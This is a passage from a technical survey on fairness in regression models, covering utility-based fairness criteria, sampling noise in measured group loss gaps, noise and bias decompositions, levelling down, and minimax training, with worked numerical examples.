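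In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) use a benefit function that compares the prediction for a person with the outcome that person deserves. Their simplest example is the prediction minus the outcome, and another is the prediction divided by the outcome. Both assume that a higher prediction is better for the person. They then imagine a risk-averse individual who will become one of the people receiving predictions but does not know which. That individual's expected utility is the average of bᵅ, where b is the benefit and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α means more aversion to risk.

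The table uses the benefit function from their regression experiments, b = prediction − outcome + 1, with α = 0.5.

| Group | Prediction minus outcome | MSE | Average benefit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 for half, −0.5 for half | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| B | +0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| C | −0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 for everyone | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

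Groups A, B and C have the same loss but very different benefits, and group B benefits more than group D, even though group D's predictions are perfect. Heidari and colleagues point out that if benefit were all that mattered, the best model would predict the highest possible value for everyone. They therefore minimise the ordinary loss while keeping expected utility above a chosen level. On the crime data, they found that requiring a high level of utility mainly made the model add a similar amount to every prediction. This removed most underprediction but did not reduce the difference between the groups' average predictions. The dataset is an odd choice, since it is not obvious that a neighbourhood benefits from a higher predicted crime rate.

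They also have a good argument against looking only at gaps. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model has no gap, but the second leaves four people clearly better off and the fifth only 0.02 worse off. Almost anyone would choose the second model if they did not know which person they would be.

Loss is a good measure of utility when errors in both directions harm the person and the harm grows roughly as the loss does. A student placed in the wrong maths class suffers whether the class is too hard or too easy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), which studies linear regression with two groups, interprets each group's squared error as a loss per person. A planner then minimises an average of the two, weighted by how much an error in each group matters to society. This makes sense for the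 maths class, but not for a loan, where errors in one direction benefit the applicant.

Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, in *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, define group equitability as equal average utility in every group. They apply it to classification, but it carries over to regression and connects several criteria:

- If a person's utility is the prediction itself, equitability requires equal average predictions.
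- If it is the prediction minus the outcome, equitability requires equal average residuals.
- If it is minus the squared error, equitability requires equal MSE.

Calders and colleagues' constraints are the first two of these, so those who disagree about which criterion to use may be disagreeing about what people want.

Hossain and colleagues also define group envy-freeness, which requires a group's members, on average, to like their own outcomes at least as much as they would like the other group's. If everyone wants a larger loan, this again means comparing average predictions. The criterion differs from that comparison when people want different things, as with job advertisements, because one group may be content with outcomes that the other would dislike.

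Low loss does not guarantee equal utility. Hossain and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the classifier with the lowest loss can be about as unequal in utility as any classifier. They also proved that a classifier built without knowledge of people's utilities can guarantee equitability only by choosing every person's class uniformly at random. These are worst-case results, and loss and utility may be closely related in a particular application, but a developer would need to check whether they are.

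Utilities are hard to measure and compare, which makes checking difficult. Hossain and colleagues scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, which assumes that everyone has the same total at stake. Money provides a common unit, though losing $1,000 hurts a poor borrower more than a rich one. In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) use monetary values to show how much a comparison of probabilities can miss. Suppose a college admits 80 percent of each group, but the share of admitted students who finish is 20 percentage points lower in one group. If finishing is worth 170,000 and every other result is worth nothing, the average difference in utility is 0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000 = 27,200 per applicant, even though demographic parity holds. This example involves a yes/no decision, but a gap in a regressor's loss also has to be converted into utility before anyone can say whether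 it is large.

### Gaps that arise by chance

An auditor estimates each group's loss from a sample, so a gap will appear even if the true losses are equal. Suppose residuals are normally distributed with an MSE of 1 in every group, and the sample has 50 people from each. Each group's measured MSE then has a standard error of 0.2. With two groups, the gap between them averages about 0.23. With 16 groups, the gap between the highest and lowest MSE averages about 0.7.

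Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all the usual summaries overstate disparity in this way, including the largest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance across groups. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. If an auditor finds a larger gap by language than by age, the reason may therefore be only that there are more language groups than age groups. Their examples are binary classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to average losses.

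The crime results of Wang and colleagues may have this problem, because some of their 16 groups of communities are extremely small. Under ordinary training, the highest group MSE averaged 1.10 and the lowest about 0.03, compared with 0.41 overall. Some of that difference may be real, but a group of a few communities can easily have a very low or very high MSE by chance.

For the variance across groups, Lum and colleagues give a simple correction:

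corrected variance = observed variance of group losses − average squared standard error

In the example with an MSE of 1 everywhere, the observed variance averages 0.04. The squared standard error is also 0.04, so the corrected variance averages zero. The largest gap has no such simple correction, which is a good reason to report the variance as well.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. They are usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one and recalculates the measure each time. The original sample already contains random differences between groups, and resampling adds a second set of about the same size. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract almost twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap result. They tested this on 100 groups of 50 people, with true accuracy ranging from 10 to 90 percent across groups. Intervals that should have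 contained the true variance 95 percent of the time did so 15 percent of the time without correction, 68 percent with the single correction and 95 percent with the double correction. When all groups had the same true accuracy, only the double-corrected intervals ever contained the true variance.

The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. For an income classifier on the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

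Even with these corrections, a small group with heavy-tailed errors, meaning rare but serious ones, will often look better served than it is. In the earlier example, 10 percent of group B had an error of 10 and everyone else had none. If the auditor samples ten people from group B, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them has a large error. The estimated MSE and its standard error are then both zero, although the group's true MSE is 10.

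Chance also affects how we should read one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. To imitate unknown sensitive attributes, they split the test data into random groups 100 times and ranked three training methods by the gaps. Their own method had the smallest maximum disparity in every trial with 10 or 20 groups. But random groups do not differ systematically, so these gaps consist entirely of sampling noise, which is smaller when individual losses vary less. The experiment therefore confirms that the method makes individual losses more alike, but it gives little evidence about groups defined by race or sex, whose losses may differ systematically.

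### Testing for a difference

Shuffling group labels can test independence, but it is not generally a valid test of whether two groups have the same average loss. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that the groups' losses may have equal averages but different spreads, which shuffling mixes together.

Suppose 900 people in group A have losses with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 people in group B have losses with the same average but a standard deviation of 3. The gap between the two sample averages has a standard error of 0.30, but the shuffled data give an estimate of 0.14. A test that should report a false gap 5 percent of the time then does so about 36 percent of the time. If the larger group has the larger spread instead, the test almost never reports a false gap, but it would also miss many real ones.

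The remedy is to divide the gap by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle. In one simulation by DiCiccio and colleagues, prediction errors were uncorrelated with a sensitive attribute but varied much more at some values of the attribute than at others. At the 5 percent level, the unadjusted test in FairTest, an open-source package, raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the adjusted test. The adjustment also works for regression losses if the samples are large.

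A larger sample also lets the test detect smaller gaps, so with enough data, almost any regressor will have a statistically significant gap. An auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris test for error parity, which is stricter than equal average loss because it requires errors to have the same distribution in every group. (Hu and colleagues use the same name for equal average absolute error.) The auditor chooses a signed or unsigned error measure, then applies the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions and is more sensitive to their tails than the KS test. If the test finds a difference, the auditor shuffles the group labels to see whether the groups differ in mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the errors are) or kurtosis (how heavy the tails are).

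They applied this to forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. One group contained the 2,494 counties where the share of non-Hispanic White residents was above the national figure of almost 60 percent, and the other contained the remaining 648. They tested four forecasting models and an ensemble that combined many forecasts, each with at least 44,000 forecasts. All five failed the test at the 1 percent level. The ensemble's forecasts were on average 10 percent too low in the first group and 6 percent too low in the second. The Johns Hopkins model's forecasts were right on average in the first group and 6 percent too high in the second, where the errors also varied almost twice as much.

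The statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from 44,000 forecasts. The same counties appear in many weeks, and a county's errors in neighbouring weeks are probably similar, so the data contain far fewer than 44,000 independent observations. The shuffling step also lacks the adjustment that DiCiccio and colleagues recommend, which matters here because the groups' errors have different spreads. For the Johns Hopkins model, the kurtosis was 940 in one group and 1,550 in the other, but even this difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each error, so a few very inaccurate forecasts can produce values this large.

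A more serious problem is that Gursoy and Kakadiaris treat a regressor as fair if the first test finds no significant difference, even though a small sample may contain too little information to detect one. They say the method works well with small samples, because two groups of five people allow 252 arrangements of the labels, enough for a p-value below 1 percent. But this only means that a significant result is possible. In the earlier example, five people from group B would all have zero error 59 percent of the time. An auditor who wants to show that a regressor is fair needs a confidence interval for the gap that excludes any difference large enough to matter.

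### Intersecting groups and rare outcomes

Comparing groups by one attribute at a time can hide differences within them. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained ordinary regressors on three datasets and compared mean absolute errors by race, first for everyone and then separately for men and women. A positive figure means the error was higher for the group they class as privileged, which is either White people or non-Black, non-Hispanic people, depending on the dataset.

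| Dataset and outcome | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, undergraduate grades | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |
| NLSY, income | +26.8% | +48.6% | −3.3% |
| COMPAS, reoffending score | +1.0% | −1.4% | +13.9% |

On COMPAS, the racial gap almost disappears when men and women are pooled, but among women it is 13.9 percent. The NLSY result shows how much the choice of loss matters. The average error was $29,277 for non-Black, non-Hispanic men and $19,707 for Black and Hispanic men. If the first group has higher incomes, as seems likely, its errors relative to income could be smaller than the second group's. The comparison has no margins of error, and the smallest NLSY group has 453 people, of whom only about 90 would be in the test data.

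Germino and colleagues' other concern is that some outcomes matter more than others. They define a relevance function, which gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1. For any cutoff t, they take only the people whose outcomes have a relevance of at least t, and find the highest and lowest MSE among all combinations of sensitive attributes. Intersectional Divergence (ID) is the average gap over all cutoffs:

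ID = average over t from 0 to 1 of [highest group MSE − lowest group MSE, among people with relevance ≥ t]

Suppose a lender predicts risk scores, and 20 percent of each group is high-risk. In group A, all errors are 2. In group B, the errors are 1 for low-risk people and 6 for high-risk people. The mean absolute error is 2 in both groups, so an auditor comparing that measure finds no disparity. Now suppose low-risk outcomes have a relevance of 0.5 and high-risk outcomes have a relevance of 1. For relevance cutoffs up to 0.5, the MSE includes everyone and is 4 for group A and 8 for group B, a gap of 4. Above 0.5, it includes only high-risk people and is 4 for group A and 36 for group B, a gap of 32. ID is therefore 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 32 = 18.

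That number depends heavily on the relevance function. If low-risk outcomes had a relevance of 0.9, ID would be only 6.8. Ideally, an expert in the field would set the function. When no expert is available, Germino and colleagues derive it from the data, making extreme outcomes the most relevant and the median the least. This is reasonable for finding dangerous mistakes about unusual people, but wrong if the important decisions concern people near the median, such as borrowers close to a lender's cutoff.

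The curves behind the score may be more useful than the score. On the NLSY data, they showed that the model never predicted an income above $150,000 for Black or Hispanic men, or for non-Black, non-Hispanic women, even though some people in both groups earned more.

Germino and colleagues also trained regressors to reduce ID. Over 80 runs on four datasets, a version that gave equal weight to fairness and to accuracy on relevant outcomes had the best average rank of 13 methods on ID, at 3.3. It also had the best average rank on the ordinary gap in mean absolute error, at 3.9, even though the method does not target that gap directly. Its average rank on overall MSE was 6.8, compared with 1.6 for the best ordinary regressor.

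Combining attributes makes the sampling problem much worse. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups, and raising the cutoff leaves fewer people in each. If only a tenth of the smallest NLSY group in the test data has highly relevant outcomes, the auditor has about nine people. Because ID uses the highest and lowest group MSE at every cutoff, it will tend to be well above zero even for a regressor that serves all groups equally. Germino and colleagues acknowledge that the groups shrink and suggest oversampling, which means repeating or synthesising records from small groups. This may help in training, but copies of nine people add no information about how well the model serves the rest of their group.

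## Why groups have different losses

If a regressor has a higher loss for one group and an auditor has ruled out chance, that group's outcomes may be harder to predict from the available features, or the regressor may predict them less accurately than it could.

### Irreducible noise and excess loss

Squared loss splits exactly into these two parts. Let f\*(x, a) again be the best possible prediction, the average outcome for people in group a with features x. For any regressor f,

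group a's MSE = average of Var(Y | x, a) + average of [f(x) − f\*(x, a)]²

where both averages run over the members of group a. The variance term is the irreducible noise, the variation among people whom the features cannot tell apart. No regressor can get below it without new features. The squared distance from f\* is the excess loss.

Suppose the MSE is 4 in group A and 9 in group B. At least three explanations fit.

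| Explanation | Noise, A | Noise, B | Excess, A | Excess, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is harder to predict | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The regressor suits B badly | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| The regressor suits A badly | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The raw gap is 5 in every row. In the last row, a better regressor could help only the group with the lower loss.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for binary outcomes in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They consider equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness because even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ.

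Such a gap can arise even if the features predict outcomes in the same way in both groups. Suppose medical costs vary around the best prediction with a variance of 1 for young people and 9 for old people. If 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B are young, the noise is 2.6 in group A and 5.8 in group B. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting one group so that its features match the other's. Giving group B group A's age mix would reduce its noise to 2.6, showing that the gap comes from the difference in age. They warn that such comparisons can fail if some people are selectively missing from the data and the auditor doesn't know how the selection worked.

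### Too little data

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split excess loss further. Imagine training the same kind of model on many random training sets. Bias is the squared distance between the average of the resulting predictions and the best prediction. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around their average. On average over training sets,

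group MSE = noise + bias + variance

The remedy for a gap in loss between groups depends on whether they differ in bias, variance or noise. If bias differs, a more flexible model should help, because the current one is probably too rigid for one group, like a straight line fitted to outcomes that follow a curve. If variance differs, more training data should help. If noise differs, only new features can reduce the gap without making predictions worse.

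To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's loss, where n is the number of training records. Suppose the loss in both groups is 0.2 + 3/√n, with 10,000 records from group A and 1,000 from group B. The losses are then 0.23 for A and 0.295 for B, and 9,000 more records from group B would close the gap without raising group A's loss.

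In one experiment, they predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The MSE was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. They forecast that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap completely. More data helped less on the Adult income task, a yes/no problem. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40 percent, but they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

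Noise is very hard to estimate when there are many features, because few people share the same feature values. On the Adult dataset, one method estimated the lowest achievable error rate for men at between 0.1 and 4 percent, and another estimated it at between 10 and 19 percent. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one is wrong.

We can compare two regressors on a group without knowing its noise, because the noise adds the same amount to both MSEs. The difference in their MSEs is therefore the difference in their excess losses. If a new regressor with the same features lowers group B's true MSE from 9 to 6, the old one had an excess loss of at least 3. But failing to find a better regressor does not prove that the excess loss is zero.

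Collecting equal numbers of records from each group does not guarantee equal losses. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses one linear regressor shared by two groups, first assuming that the developer knows how each group's features vary. Under that assumption, an error in estimating the shared coefficients adds more loss, on average, in the group whose features have larger squared values. If the slope is off by 0.1, the expected added loss is 0.04 in a group whose squared feature averages 4 and 0.01 in a group where it averages 1, regardless of which group supplied more data.

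Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected losses only if it is given new information or adds bias or variance. This is because equal losses require differences in bias and variance that exactly offset the difference in noise, and the best regressor has no bias or variance. In the first row of the table above, group A's loss would have to rise from 4 to at least 9.

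### The same noise for everyone

Groups can have different losses even with unlimited data, correct outcomes and equally noisy measurements for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a simple example, retold here as a story about exams.

A university wants to predict each applicant's exam result, which equals their true knowledge z. Knowledge is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in group 0, and with a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 in group 1. The university sees only a test score x, which is z plus random noise with a variance of 1. Group 0 is twice as large as group 1. (One sentence in the paper says the reverse, but the published figures require this.)

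The overall mean of z is 2. Its variance is 8/3, of which 2/3 lies within the groups and 2 between them. Least squares gives a slope of

Var(z) / [Var(z) + Var(noise)] = (8/3) / (8/3 + 1) = 8/11

Part of a high test score is luck, so the slope is below 1 and the line pulls predictions towards the overall mean. An average member of group 1 has z = 4 but gets a prediction of 3.45, while an average member of group 0 has z = 1 and gets 1.27. The mean residual is 6/11 in group 1 and −3/11 in group 0, a gap of 0.82. The MSE is 0.90 in group 1 and 0.64 in group 0, a gap of 0.26.

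Khani and Liang derive general formulas for both gaps. With one feature and a true slope of 1, let Λ be the amount by which the fitted slope falls short, here 3/11. If the groups have means μ₀ and μ₁, variances v₀ and v₁, and population shares p₀ and p₁, then

gap in mean residual = Λ · |μ₁ − μ₀|

gap in squared error = Λ² · |(v₁ − v₀) − (p₁ − p₀) · (μ₁ − μ₀)²|

The residual gap therefore comes from differences in means. The squared-error gap comes from differences in variance and, if the means also differ, from differences in group size. In the example, making the groups equally large would reduce the squared-error gap from 0.26 to 0.03, but the mean residuals would still differ by 0.75.

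The university could add group membership as a feature. Least squares then predicts 0.6 + 0.4x for group 0 and 2.4 + 0.4x for group 1, which pulls each prediction towards the mean of that person's group. The mean residual becomes zero in both groups, and both MSEs fall. But two applicants from different groups who each score 2.5 now get predictions of 1.6 and 3.4. If both have a true knowledge of 2.5, one prediction is 0.9 too low and the other 0.9 too high. Khani and Liang call this kind of difference counterfactual loss discrepancy, and it is zero for the regressor that ignores group.

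| Regressor | MSE, group 0 | MSE, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, using score and group | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Least squares with group | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Least squares without group | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Test score taken at face value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The best possible regressor has no excess loss, so the 0.17 gap between its losses on the two groups comes entirely from irreducible noise. The test is equally noisy for everyone, but knowledge varies more in group 1, so the same score leaves more uncertainty about the knowledge of someone in that group. Using the score itself as the prediction removes both gaps and gives people with equal scores the same prediction, but raises the loss in both groups.

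Using group membership also makes the regressor slower to adapt. If group 1's mean knowledge fell to 1, the same as group 0's, the old regressor would still add 1.8 to the predictions for group 1. Khani and Liang show that this error shrinks only gradually as the developer retrains on more new data. Without the group feature, the residual gap would disappear immediately.

They tested the theory on three datasets by adding more and more noise to every feature except group membership, and separately by dropping features in random order. They standardised the outcomes to a variance of 1 and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The last two columns of the table show the results as noise increased.

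| Dataset | Larger group's share | Difference in mean outcome | Difference in variance | Squared-error gap | Residual gap without group feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, by race | 50% | 1.10 | 0.96 | Grew | Grew |
| Law School, by race | 86% | 0.87 | 0.01 | Grew only without group feature | Grew |
| Law School, by sex | 56% | 0.005 | 0.04 | Did not grow | Did not grow |
| Portuguese students, by sex | 59% | 0.26 | 0.12 | Did not grow | Grew |

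The formulas predict this pattern. The comparison of Law School students by race is the most informative because the groups have almost the same variance but very different sizes, and including the group feature removes the effect of size. However, the experiments show only that extra noise widens gaps, and they do not measure how much of the original gaps came from noise.

### Different outcomes or different predictions

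A person's squared loss depends only on their outcome and their prediction. Two groups can therefore have different MSEs only if their outcomes are distributed differently, or if people with the same outcome get different predictions depending on group. Chi and colleagues turn this into an upper bound. If all outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M, the bound is

gap in MSE ≤ 8M² · (total variation distance between the groups' outcomes) + 3M · D

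D is the absolute difference between the groups' mean predictions at each outcome, averaged over the outcomes of whichever group gives the smaller average.

The bound is false as printed, because D compares only mean predictions. Suppose every outcome is 0. The regressor predicts +1 for half of group 0 and −1 for the other half, and 0 for everyone in group 1. The groups' MSEs are 1 and 0, but both terms of the bound are zero. The proof works if 4M replaces 3M and D is instead the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' whole distributions of predictions at each outcome. The corrected D is zero when separation holds, so a regressor that satisfies separation has equal losses whenever the groups' outcomes have the same distribution.

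The bound is more useful for explaining why a gap arises than for estimating its size. No gap in MSE can exceed 4M², and the outcome term alone exceeds this maximum once the total variation distance is above one half. An upper bound also cannot show that a gap must exist, so it does not support Chi and colleagues' conclusion that a gap is inevitable when outcome distributions differ. A perfect regressor has no gap whatever the outcomes are, and the university that takes test scores at face value has none either.

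### Which pairs of losses are possible

Chi and colleagues also plot one group's loss against the other's. Their upper bound confines a regressor to a strip around the diagonal, where the losses are equal. A lower bound on the sum of the two losses, similar to Zhao's, cuts off the end of the strip nearest zero. The remaining region has two bottom corners, one on each side of the diagonal. Minimising overall loss favours the corner where the larger group has the lower loss. The plot shows why ordinary training need not make the losses equal, but it is only a sketch, because both bounds change with the regressor and there may be no regressor at either corner.

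Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study which pairs of group losses an algorithm can reach in a model with yes/no decisions. They call the features group-balanced if each group has a lower loss than the other under its own best algorithm, and group-skewed otherwise. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* applies this to linear regression, where the features are balanced as long as the noisier group's extra noise is no larger than the amount that group's best regressor would add to the other group's loss.

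Suppose the noise is 4 in group A and 1 in group B, and one regressor with slope b is used for both. The best slope is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the squared feature averages 2 in each group. The loss is then 4 + 2b² for group A and 1 + 2(1 − b)² for group B.

| Slope | Loss, A | Loss, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for B) | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 (best for A) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
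| −0.25 (equal losses) | 4.13 | 4.13 | 0 |

These features are group-skewed because group A has the higher loss even with its own best slope. Moving the slope from 1 to 0 lowers group A's loss and raises group B's, which many people would accept. Closing the last part of the gap raises both groups' losses and gives group B a slope with the wrong sign. Liang and colleagues prove that raising both losses to narrow the gap can sometimes be justified on fairness grounds if the features are skewed, but never if they are balanced.

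If the regressor may use group membership, each group can have its own slope, and the losses fall to 4 for group A and 1 for group B. This is at least as good for both groups as any row of the table, but it leaves a gap of 3. The only way to close the gap with the same features is to make group B's predictions worse, which does not help group A.

### Better features

Better measurement can reduce both groups' losses and the gap between them. In the university example, if each applicant takes four independent tests and the university averages the scores, the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The MSE of least squares without group membership then falls from 0.64 to 0.22 in group 0 and from 0.90 to 0.25 in group 1. Khani and Liang similarly recommend measuring features more than once to estimate the noise and correct for it.

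Evidence from classification also suggests that training methods have limited room to improve. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) estimated the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach under a given fairness constraint. On standard datasets, the best existing methods already came close to this limit. But they became much less effective when groups had different patterns of missing values, and the remedy would be to collect those values.

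A new feature that is informative mainly for the better-served group will widen the gap between groups, so developers need to know where information is lacking. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of people in which the groups' errors differ most. On the Adult income dataset, the classifier missed 41 percent of high earners among women in executive and managerial jobs, but only 16 percent among men in those jobs. In other occupations, it missed 54 percent among women and 46 percent among men. They suggest that finer job categories for managers might help.

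Chi and colleagues object that collecting more data or features is often slow, expensive or impossible, for example in education. A developer can still change the training objective, which can help when the gap comes from excess loss. If the gap comes from noise, however, equalizing losses requires making predictions for some group worse than the available features allow.

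## Regressors that equalise or cap group losses

A developer who knows the group of each person in the training data can build a requirement about group losses into training. Let L_a(f) be the average loss of regressor f in group a, and L(f) its average loss over everyone. Researchers have mainly proposed three requirements.

- Equal group loss: minimise L(f) among regressors for which L_a(f) is the same in every group.
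- Minimax: minimise the largest of the group losses, max L_a(f).
- Bounded group loss: minimise L(f) among regressors with L_a(f) ≤ ζ_a for every group a, where ζ_a is a cap that someone chooses.

People who favour equal loss think a model should work as well for one group as for another. Chi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts healthcare spending, whose stakeholders would not want large differences in error between groups. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) prefer minimax because it makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and they suspect that people who ask for equal errors often hope the higher error will fall to the level of the lower one. Agarwal and colleagues defend caps on each group's loss as a guarantee of acceptable service, for example so that speech recognition works for every group or so that no group of loan applicants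 faces very large errors.

### What a constant prediction does

The three requirements can lead to very different regressors, even when the regressor predicts the same number c for everyone. A group's MSE is then

MSE = variance of the group's outcomes + (c − the group's mean outcome)²

Suppose outcomes have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in group A, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 in group B. Predicting 70 for everyone gives both groups an MSE of 500 (100 + 400 for A and 400 + 100 for B), even though 70 is well above both means. The table compares this with other constants, for groups of equal size.

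| Requirement | Prediction | MSE, A | MSE, B | Overall MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lowest overall loss) | 55 | 125 | 425 | 275 |
| Cap of 410 on each group | 56.8 | 147 | 410 | 278 |
| Minimax | 60 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Equal loss | 70 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Going from 55 to 60 helps group B. Going from 60 to 70 closes the gap, but it harms both groups.

For two groups with different means, an equalising constant always exists. Each group's MSE contains c², so c² cancels when we subtract one MSE from the other. What remains is a straight line in c, which crosses zero exactly once. If the means are m_A and m_B and the variances are v_A and v_B, it crosses at

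c = (m_A + m_B)/2 + (v_B − v_A) / [2(m_B − m_A)]

This constant becomes more extreme as the group means get closer. If group B's mean were 51, the constant would be 200.5 and both groups would have an MSE of about 22,750.

If two groups have the same mean outcome, a constant predictor equalises their losses only when their variances also match. Chi and colleagues state in a proposition that any constant predictor gives equal losses if the groups have the same mean outcome and the same mean squared outcome, and they add that real data rarely meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since predicting 70 equalises losses for two groups that differ in both mean and mean squared outcome.

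With three groups, one number has to satisfy two equations, which is generally impossible. If group C has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, predicting 70 gives it an MSE of only 100.

This limit does not apply to the uniform regressor, which predicts 0.5 for everyone when outcomes are 0 or 1. Everyone's squared error is 0.25, so any number of groups have equal losses. A constant prediction gives everyone the same loss only if every outcome is equally far from it, which is impossible when outcomes take more than two values. If exam marks run from 0 to 100, predicting 50 for everyone gives a squared error of 0 for a student who earns 50 and 2,500 for one who earns 100.

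### Levelling down

Philosophers use "levelling down" to mean achieving equality by making the better-off worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that group fairness methods often do this. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and at some point the developers decide they cannot accept more. If a gap remains, they can close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". Those patients then miss their follow-up scans, and no Black patient benefits.

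Mittelstadt and colleagues blame levelling down on the way researchers define fairness. An equality criterion limits the gap in performance between groups but not the level of performance, so a system that misses every cancer satisfies it. They object that levelling down harms people needlessly, shows too little concern for those affected, can stigmatise groups, and wastes a chance to improve data or access to care. They also criticise reporting only the gap, because it doesn't show whether anyone became better off.

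Diana and colleagues explain that a regression algorithm that enforces equal losses gives each group a weight in training, and that this weight can become negative if the group's loss is too low. Training then makes predictions for that group worse to raise its loss. Negative weights also prevent ordinary least squares from finding the best regressor, because the weighted squared error may no longer have a minimum.

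On one dataset, hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul with the four seasons as groups, the weights never became negative, so Diana and colleagues could compare equal loss with minimax. Equal loss differed only in raising the errors for winter and autumn to the minimax level. In a classification test on COMPAS, every group had a higher error rate under equal error, between 0.38 and 0.39, than under minimax, where the rates were between about 0.295 and 0.325.

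One reply to the levelling-down objection is that accuracy can be a competitive advantage. If a lender with limited funds can identify the safest borrowers in group A but not in group B, group B may get fewer loans because of group A's lower loss. Another reply is that a regulator could use an equality rule to push companies to collect better data on group B, since they would otherwise have to make their predictions for group A worse. This works only if better data exist and cost less than the lost accuracy. Liang and colleagues' result about group-skewed features also leaves some room for raising both groups' losses.

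Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice. That seems right for medicine, where an accurate prediction for one patient usually takes nothing from another. The conclusion is less clearly right for loans and jobs, where people compete.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, rule out levelling down by considering only Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model in the same family is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. They call this requirement "no unnecessary harm". From these models, they choose the one whose highest group loss is smallest.

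No model with equal group losses has a lower loss for any group than the minimax model, which minimises the worst-group loss. The common loss of an equal-loss model is also its worst-group loss, so it cannot be below the minimax value, and no group in the minimax model has a loss above that value. A policymaker who insists on equality can therefore start from the minimax model and worsen the predictions for the better-served groups. In regression, adding random noise with variance s² to a group's predictions raises its MSE by exactly s². Few people would defend doing that openly, which is a good argument against requiring equal losses.

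Minimax often equalises some losses anyway. If changing the regressor can still reduce the worst-off group's loss, minimax keeps changing it until another group's loss is just as high. In the table of constants, no other group's loss rises to match group B's, because 60 is already the best constant for group B.

Diana and colleagues find the minimax regressor by treating training as a game. In each round, the developer fits an ordinary weighted regression and then multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · its loss), where η sets the step size. Groups with high losses count more in the next round. The final model is a random mixture of the regressors from all rounds. If losses lie between 0 and 1, K groups require at most ln(K)/(2ε²) rounds to bring the worst-group loss within ε of the minimum. For four groups and ε = 0.01, this is about 6,900 rounds, manageable for linear regression but not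 for a large neural network.

With squared error, the developer can average the regressors' predictions instead of drawing one regressor at random. Averaging never raises a group's squared loss, and it gives two people with identical features the same prediction.

On the crime data, Diana and colleagues grouped 1,594 communities by their largest racial group. Under ordinary linear regression, white communities had the lowest MSE, 0.005, and Black communities had the highest. The paper gives the highest as 0.3, probably a misprint for 0.03, since predicting 0.5 for every community would give at most 0.25. Minimax reduced the highest MSE to just under 0.02, but raised white communities' MSE from 0.005 to only slightly below the new maximum. Black communities gained, so this is not levelling down. These results are for the training data. On the bicycle data, where each season has a few thousand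 records or fewer, errors on held-out data were nearly identical to those in training.

Minimax training can greatly reduce overall accuracy. Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. A model trained the ordinary way was 89.5 percent accurate overall but only 19 percent accurate in its worst-off group. The minimax model was 76.2 percent accurate overall and 72.6 percent accurate in its worst-off group.

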